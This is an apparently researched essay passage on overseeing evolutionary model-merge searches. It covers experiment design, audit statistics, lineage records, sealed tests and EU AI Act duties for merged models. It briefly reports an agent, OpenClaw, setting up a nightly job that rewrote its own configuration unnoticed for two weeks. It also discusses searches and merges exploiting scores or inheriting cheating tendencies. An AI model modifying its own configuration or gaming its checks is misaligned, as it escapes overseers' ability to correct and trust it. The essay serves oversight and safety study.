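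Evolution may not have caused the gap in safety, because the two searches also used different measures. The grid search chose merges by their accuracy on the benchmarks, while evolution chose them by how well they predicted the specialists' answers. The second measure rewards imitating the specialist, which was the less safe parent. In the only setting where the team repeated the evolutionary search with real benchmark questions instead of invented ones, safe responses rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, about the same as the grid search's 89.3%. The questions therefore accounted for the whole gap in that setting. A grid search is also a poor proxy for human selection, because nobody reads the models' replies.

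A direct experiment would start with a pool of adapters for one base model. Some would have a known harmful trait, such as giving bad medical advice, and others would have similar skills without it. Four groups would merge the same pool with the same merging method, scoring questions and computing budget.

| Group | Who proposes recipes | Who picks the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Hand merging | a person | the same person, after reading replies |
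| Grid search | a preset grid | highest score |
| Evolution | CMA-ES | highest score |
| Evolution with reading | CMA-ES | a person, after reading replies from the top 20 |

Nobody would see a safety test until the winning merges were fixed. Testers who didn't know which group a merge came from would then measure refusals, broad misalignment and harm within each parent's field, and compare merges of similar accuracy. If safety scores had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, about 16 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. At MERGE³'s speed of about 21 hours per search, 16 evolutionary runs would take about two weeks on one consumer graphics card.

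If evolution produced less safe merges than the grid at the same accuracy, the search would be adding risk. If only the groups with a human reader did better, the risk would come from nobody reading the replies. Equal results in all four groups would suggest that the choice of parents matters more than who or what sets the mixing weights.

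## What people must oversee when a search makes the choice

Overseeing a merge search means being able to find out what it selected and why, and to stop it or correct its result. Testing the final merge is only part of this, because a team might test a merge thoroughly and still be unable to explain why it includes a certain parent model, or to rebuild it without that parent if it turns out to be harmful.

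Most oversight has to happen before release. A team can easily stop a model while the search is running, because every candidate is on the team's own computers. Stopping it after release may be impossible, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. One public merge that Hammoud and colleagues found to be less safe than any of its parents had more than 3,000 downloads.

### What a person who merges by hand supplies

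Someone merging models by hand usually has a reason for including each parent, tries few enough merges to remember them, and reads some of the merged models' replies. Some of this remains when a search chooses the merge. Akiba and colleagues picked the parents of their Japanese mathematics model and could explain each choice, but they could not have explained the mixing weights in the same way, since the search chose those only because they scored best. In EvoGM, merged models replace the original parents after each round, so the reasons for the parents are lost too.

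A search raises the number of candidate merges from dozens to hundreds or thousands, so people have to choose which replies to read. Reading 20 replies from each of the top 20 candidates would take less than seven hours, at a minute for each of the 400 replies. This would expose a merge that never finishes its answers, but there is about a 36% chance that a fault affecting 5% of a merge's replies would not appear in any of the 20 sampled.

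Defenders of search can fairly reply that merging by hand was also trial and error. Hobbyists copied one another's recipes and chased leaderboard positions, and they may have made up their reasons for a mixing weight after seeing the result. In a search, every recipe must be expressed as numbers before the merge can be built. For the Japanese mathematics model, a complete log of 1,000 recipes would hold only 6,000 numbers, plus the scores. If the team also keeps the parents, questions, software versions and random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), somebody else can repeat the run, which they couldn't do with a hobbyist's intuition.

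A log makes a search largely reproducible by recording what it did, but the only reason it records for a choice is the score. People still have to read the merged model's replies. Song and Zheng note that toolkits such as mergekit have opened advanced merging to people without deep knowledge of the algorithms. Many people who run a search may therefore never have learned from merging by hand what a damaged merge looks like.

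### From the designer's aim to the model's own tendencies

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) separate three things an overseer might otherwise treat as one. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including the unstated wish that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. Agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn and act.

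In biological evolution, for example, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, but people pursue food and sex, which helped their ancestors do both. Those drives can misfire when the environment changes, as hunger does where food is plentiful.

For the Japanese mathematics model, the ideal objective was a model that reasons well in Japanese, and the explicit incentive was a correct last number with reasoning in Japanese. An overseer can compare the two by reading the scoring rule and some high-scoring answers. Agent incentives matter more when the parent models are agents than when the merge only answers questions, because the merge might inherit a tendency to cheat. Finding that tendency requires tests in situations the search never scored.

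Ecoffet and colleagues focus mainly on open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed goal. Its explicit incentive is often only a guess about what will lead to useful results, and they compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. They also see a possible benefit in agents departing from the incentives that shaped them, because much of what people value goes beyond reproduction. Someone who orders a merged model for mathematics has little use for such departures. An ordinary merge search has a fixed score and is closer to what they call directed search, while novelty search and AC/DC influence the result more indirectly.

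### Safety certificates that expire

In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that open-ended AI needs safety work before deployment because its behaviour is hard to predict, certify and trace. By their definition, a system produces novelty if, once an observer stops learning, every later output is eventually followed by one that the observer finds harder to predict.

A bounded merge search doesn't meet this definition. The parents and questions stay fixed, and CMA-ES usually narrows the range of recipes it samples, so later candidates tend to be more alike. Sheth and colleagues themselves say that a fixed reward gives an observer some basis for prediction, but in a merge search that basis covers only the score. An overseer can expect the winner to do well on the scoring questions without knowing whether it still refuses harmful requests.

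In their argument about certificates, R(A) is the harm that an observer at time t expects from an output A, and ε is the highest acceptable risk. Certification fails if an output A has R(A) ≤ ε but a later output B has R(B) > ε. A system that keeps changing can therefore pass a test today and produce something dangerous next month. In one case they cite, the AI agent OpenClaw reportedly set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later.

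This condition is weaker than open-endedness because it requires only that the tested output and the later one differ, as any two merges do. A certificate for a finished merge doesn't expire on its own, because the weights no longer change, although new uses or attacks may call for more tests. The certificate doesn't cover the merge that the same search produces next month from an updated parent, or a descendant in EvoGM's next round.

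Traceability depends more on the kind of search. Sheth and colleagues argue that in open-ended systems, small early differences can grow until nobody can reproduce a result or isolate its cause. A bounded merge search is much easier to trace because a team can replay it from the log, or remove one parent from the winning recipe, rebuild the merge and see whether a harmful behaviour disappears. Removing a parent can give misleading results when parents interact, as the layers did in Cao and colleagues' pruning experiment, but the test takes minutes. AC/DC is harder to replay because a language model writes new tasks during the run, so the team would have to store every task as well.

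Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that would suit model merging. A team runs a search for a while, copies its state, and continues each copy with a different random seed. If ten copies end with equally good scores but very different refusal rates, the refusal rate depends largely on chance, and the team can choose the safest of the ten.

### What an audit can show

Suppose a reviewer draws k merges at random from a large archive, audits them with a test that never errs, and finds no faults. If a share p of the archive is faulty, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/k. After 30 clean audits, about 10% of the archive could still be faulty. Ruling out a share above 1% at the same 5% threshold takes about 300 clean audits.

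Small archives are slightly easier to check by random sampling. If 16 of the roughly 187 adapters from an EvoPref run were faulty, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

The rule describes a random member of the archive, but the search picks the winner for its high score. A fault that helps a merge score well will be more common among the top candidates than in the archive as a whole, so the reviewer has to audit the winner itself.

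Real audits also make mistakes. Suppose an audit passes every sound merge but misses some faulty ones. The table gives the probability that a merge that passes is still faulty.

| Faulty candidates | Audit misses 10% of faults | Audit misses 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 95% | 66% | 85% |

For the middle row, suppose 50 of 100 candidates are faulty. With a 10% miss rate, 5 faulty merges and 50 sound ones pass, so 9% of the merges that pass are faulty (5/55). If 95 candidates are faulty, an average of 9.5 faulty merges pass along with 5 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the merges that pass are faulty. A reviewer therefore needs to know what kind of candidates the search tends to produce to judge how much assurance the audit provides. The miss rate can also be high for a general safety test, because merging may remove the general warning sign before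 it removes the narrow harm.

A team that reruns its search regularly may want to audit the search as well as each merge. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that, in fine-tuning, testing one saved model does not show how the next version will behave, so claims should be about the training recipe. For the small recipes it studied, a full audit took minutes to hours of computing. Auditing a merge search would take longer. At MERGE³'s 21 hours per search, 30 runs would take about 26 days on one consumer graphics card. Even if none of the 30 winning merges failed, the true failure rate could still be 10%.

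### When failed candidates come back

Suppose a search produces only faulty merges, and the audit misses 10% of them. If the team keeps changing the merge and resubmitting it, and the audit results are independent, the chance that at least one faulty merge passes is 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22.

A search that uses audit results to choose its next recipes poses a greater risk than one that makes independent attempts, because it selects for whatever passes, including faults the audit doesn't detect. The audit then becomes part of the fitness function, and its original miss rate no longer applies. This happens even when the feedback comes from a person who rejects a merge and asks the search for a similar one with fewer unsafe answers.

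Developers need to learn from failures, but they should do so with a separate development test, which they can use as often as they like, and not with the final audit. A detailed report from the final audit reveals more about the audit's blind spots than a pass or fail result, so the auditor should release details only after retiring the questions.

### What a reviewer needs

A sealed final test is a set of questions hidden from both the search and the people tuning it. The team uses it once, after it has settled on a merged model. Akiba and colleagues came close to this with their mathematics test, although they reported the best of several layer orderings on it. The case for sealing is strong because a model picked from many candidates may owe its high score to chance, and searches have exploited flaws in scores before. The questions must also cover more than the search did, including harms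 within each parent model's own field. If the merged model fails, the team needs a new sealed set for the next one, so it makes sense to prepare several.

Teams should keep lineage records for every merge, including discarded ones. Each record should list the exact version of each parent, the recipe and merging method, the seeds, the scores and the version of the test. If a team discovers a bad parent, it can then find every descendant. The closest evidence that tracking ancestry can help comes from Ofria's digital organisms, which kept evading his test until he tracked their ancestry.

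The chosen model needs its own tests even if the team has tested everything that went into it. CycleQD's final merge, for example, was never in the archive, so none of the archive's measurements apply to it.

Vetting the parent models catches problems before dilution hides the warning signs, as it did in Zhou and Rodolà's merges. Vetting can't replace the later tests, but a team can vet a parent once and reuse the result in every search.

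Finally, a person should approve any change to the tests, because it changes what the search optimizes. Krcah's second measure of jumping height, for example, blocked one exploit but rewarded another. Before approving a change, the reviewer can run earlier winners and some known bad merges through the new test. If a merge that produces gibberish now scores well, the change needs more work.

Oversight mainly requires human attention. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that relying on people to guide a search can be prohibitively expensive, and suggest studying whether models of human preferences could do some of the work. But a search could exploit the scores from such a model too. Sheth and colleagues propose layers of oversight, in which lightweight monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. People could then review a few dozen merges closely, but they would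 also need to review some that the monitors had cleared to learn what the monitors miss.

### Tests that a model writes during the search

AC/DC makes approval harder because one run produces about 1,000 tasks, which a person would need 33 hours to read at two minutes each. If a person checked a random sample of 60 and found no faulty tasks, that would suggest that fewer than about 5% of all the tasks are faulty.

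Sheth and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks for open-ended systems evolve along with the systems, since a fixed benchmark can become irrelevant. Changing the benchmark conflicts with the need for a stable comparison, because if the tasks and the merges both change, a rising score might come from better merges or easier tasks.

A team can use model-written tasks to guide the search and a fixed set of tasks written by people to measure every generation without influencing selection. A person would approve the task-writing model's instructions and the rules for accepting tasks, then check samples of the tasks. A different model could also write the fixed set, but the model that writes the search tasks should not, because it may leave the same gaps in both. No merge experiment has compared these arrangements, so this advice is based on how selection works.

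### Who is responsible for a merge

In a bounded search, it is usually clear who chose the parent models and the score, and who released the result. The law may still not treat those people as responsible for the merge. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the market. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists the main duties as technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

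Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, a term for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model.

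A merge will almost never reach that threshold. The guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is about 3 × 10²². Merging three parents with 7 billion weights each takes around 10¹¹ operations, hundreds of billions of times less than the threshold. Testing the candidates takes more computation, but still not enough. If 1,000 candidates each answer 1,000 questions at 500 tokens per answer, with two operations per weight per token, the search uses about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly 5,000 times less than the threshold.

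Elsewhere, the guidelines do mention merging. They count the training of the merged weights when a developer estimates whether a model has passed 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The annex doesn't say how to count a base that several parents share. If the base took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a merge of two parents stays below the threshold when the base is counted once but exceeds it when the base is counted twice. Counting it once seems more sensible, since the training happened only once.

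The one-third threshold is only an indication, so a merge could in principle make someone a provider by changing a model's capabilities enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the threshold. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, warn that the threshold may miss changes that need little computation but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. Merging fits that description well. A small merge that has lost its safety training is also hard to bring under the broader rule, because it may be no more capable or general than its parents and far from the most advanced models.

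Measuring behaviour directly would handle this better. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss that option in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre that does not represent the Commission's position. A regulator could compare the original and modified models' capabilities, or their answers to individual questions, and could also use proxies such as computation. For a merge, the comparison would need to include every parent model and cover refusals as well as skills.

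Even a person who becomes a provider has limited duties. They must document only the modification and summarise only the training data used for it, which may be none if the merge involved no further training. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the technical documentation unless they pose systemic risk. Someone who shares a merge outside any commercial activity may not be placing it on the market. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that the guidelines never clearly define a model, so it is uncertain whether some modified models are regulated.

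Stricter rules apply when a merged model becomes part of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its provider. A provider's duties start on 2 December 2027 for most such uses, after a delay described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission's guidelines don't affect liability under other laws, so someone who doesn't have those duties could still be liable for harm.

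For most public merges, the main record is the model card, the page of information published with a model. The card that mergekit generates lists the merging method, the parent models and the recipe. This is often enough to rebuild the merge if the parents are still available and unchanged. If a parent was an intermediate merge, though, the card may identify it only by the name of a folder on someone's computer. The card also doesn't automatically record how many candidates the search tried, which questions were used to score them, or whether anyone tested the winner on questions the search had never used.
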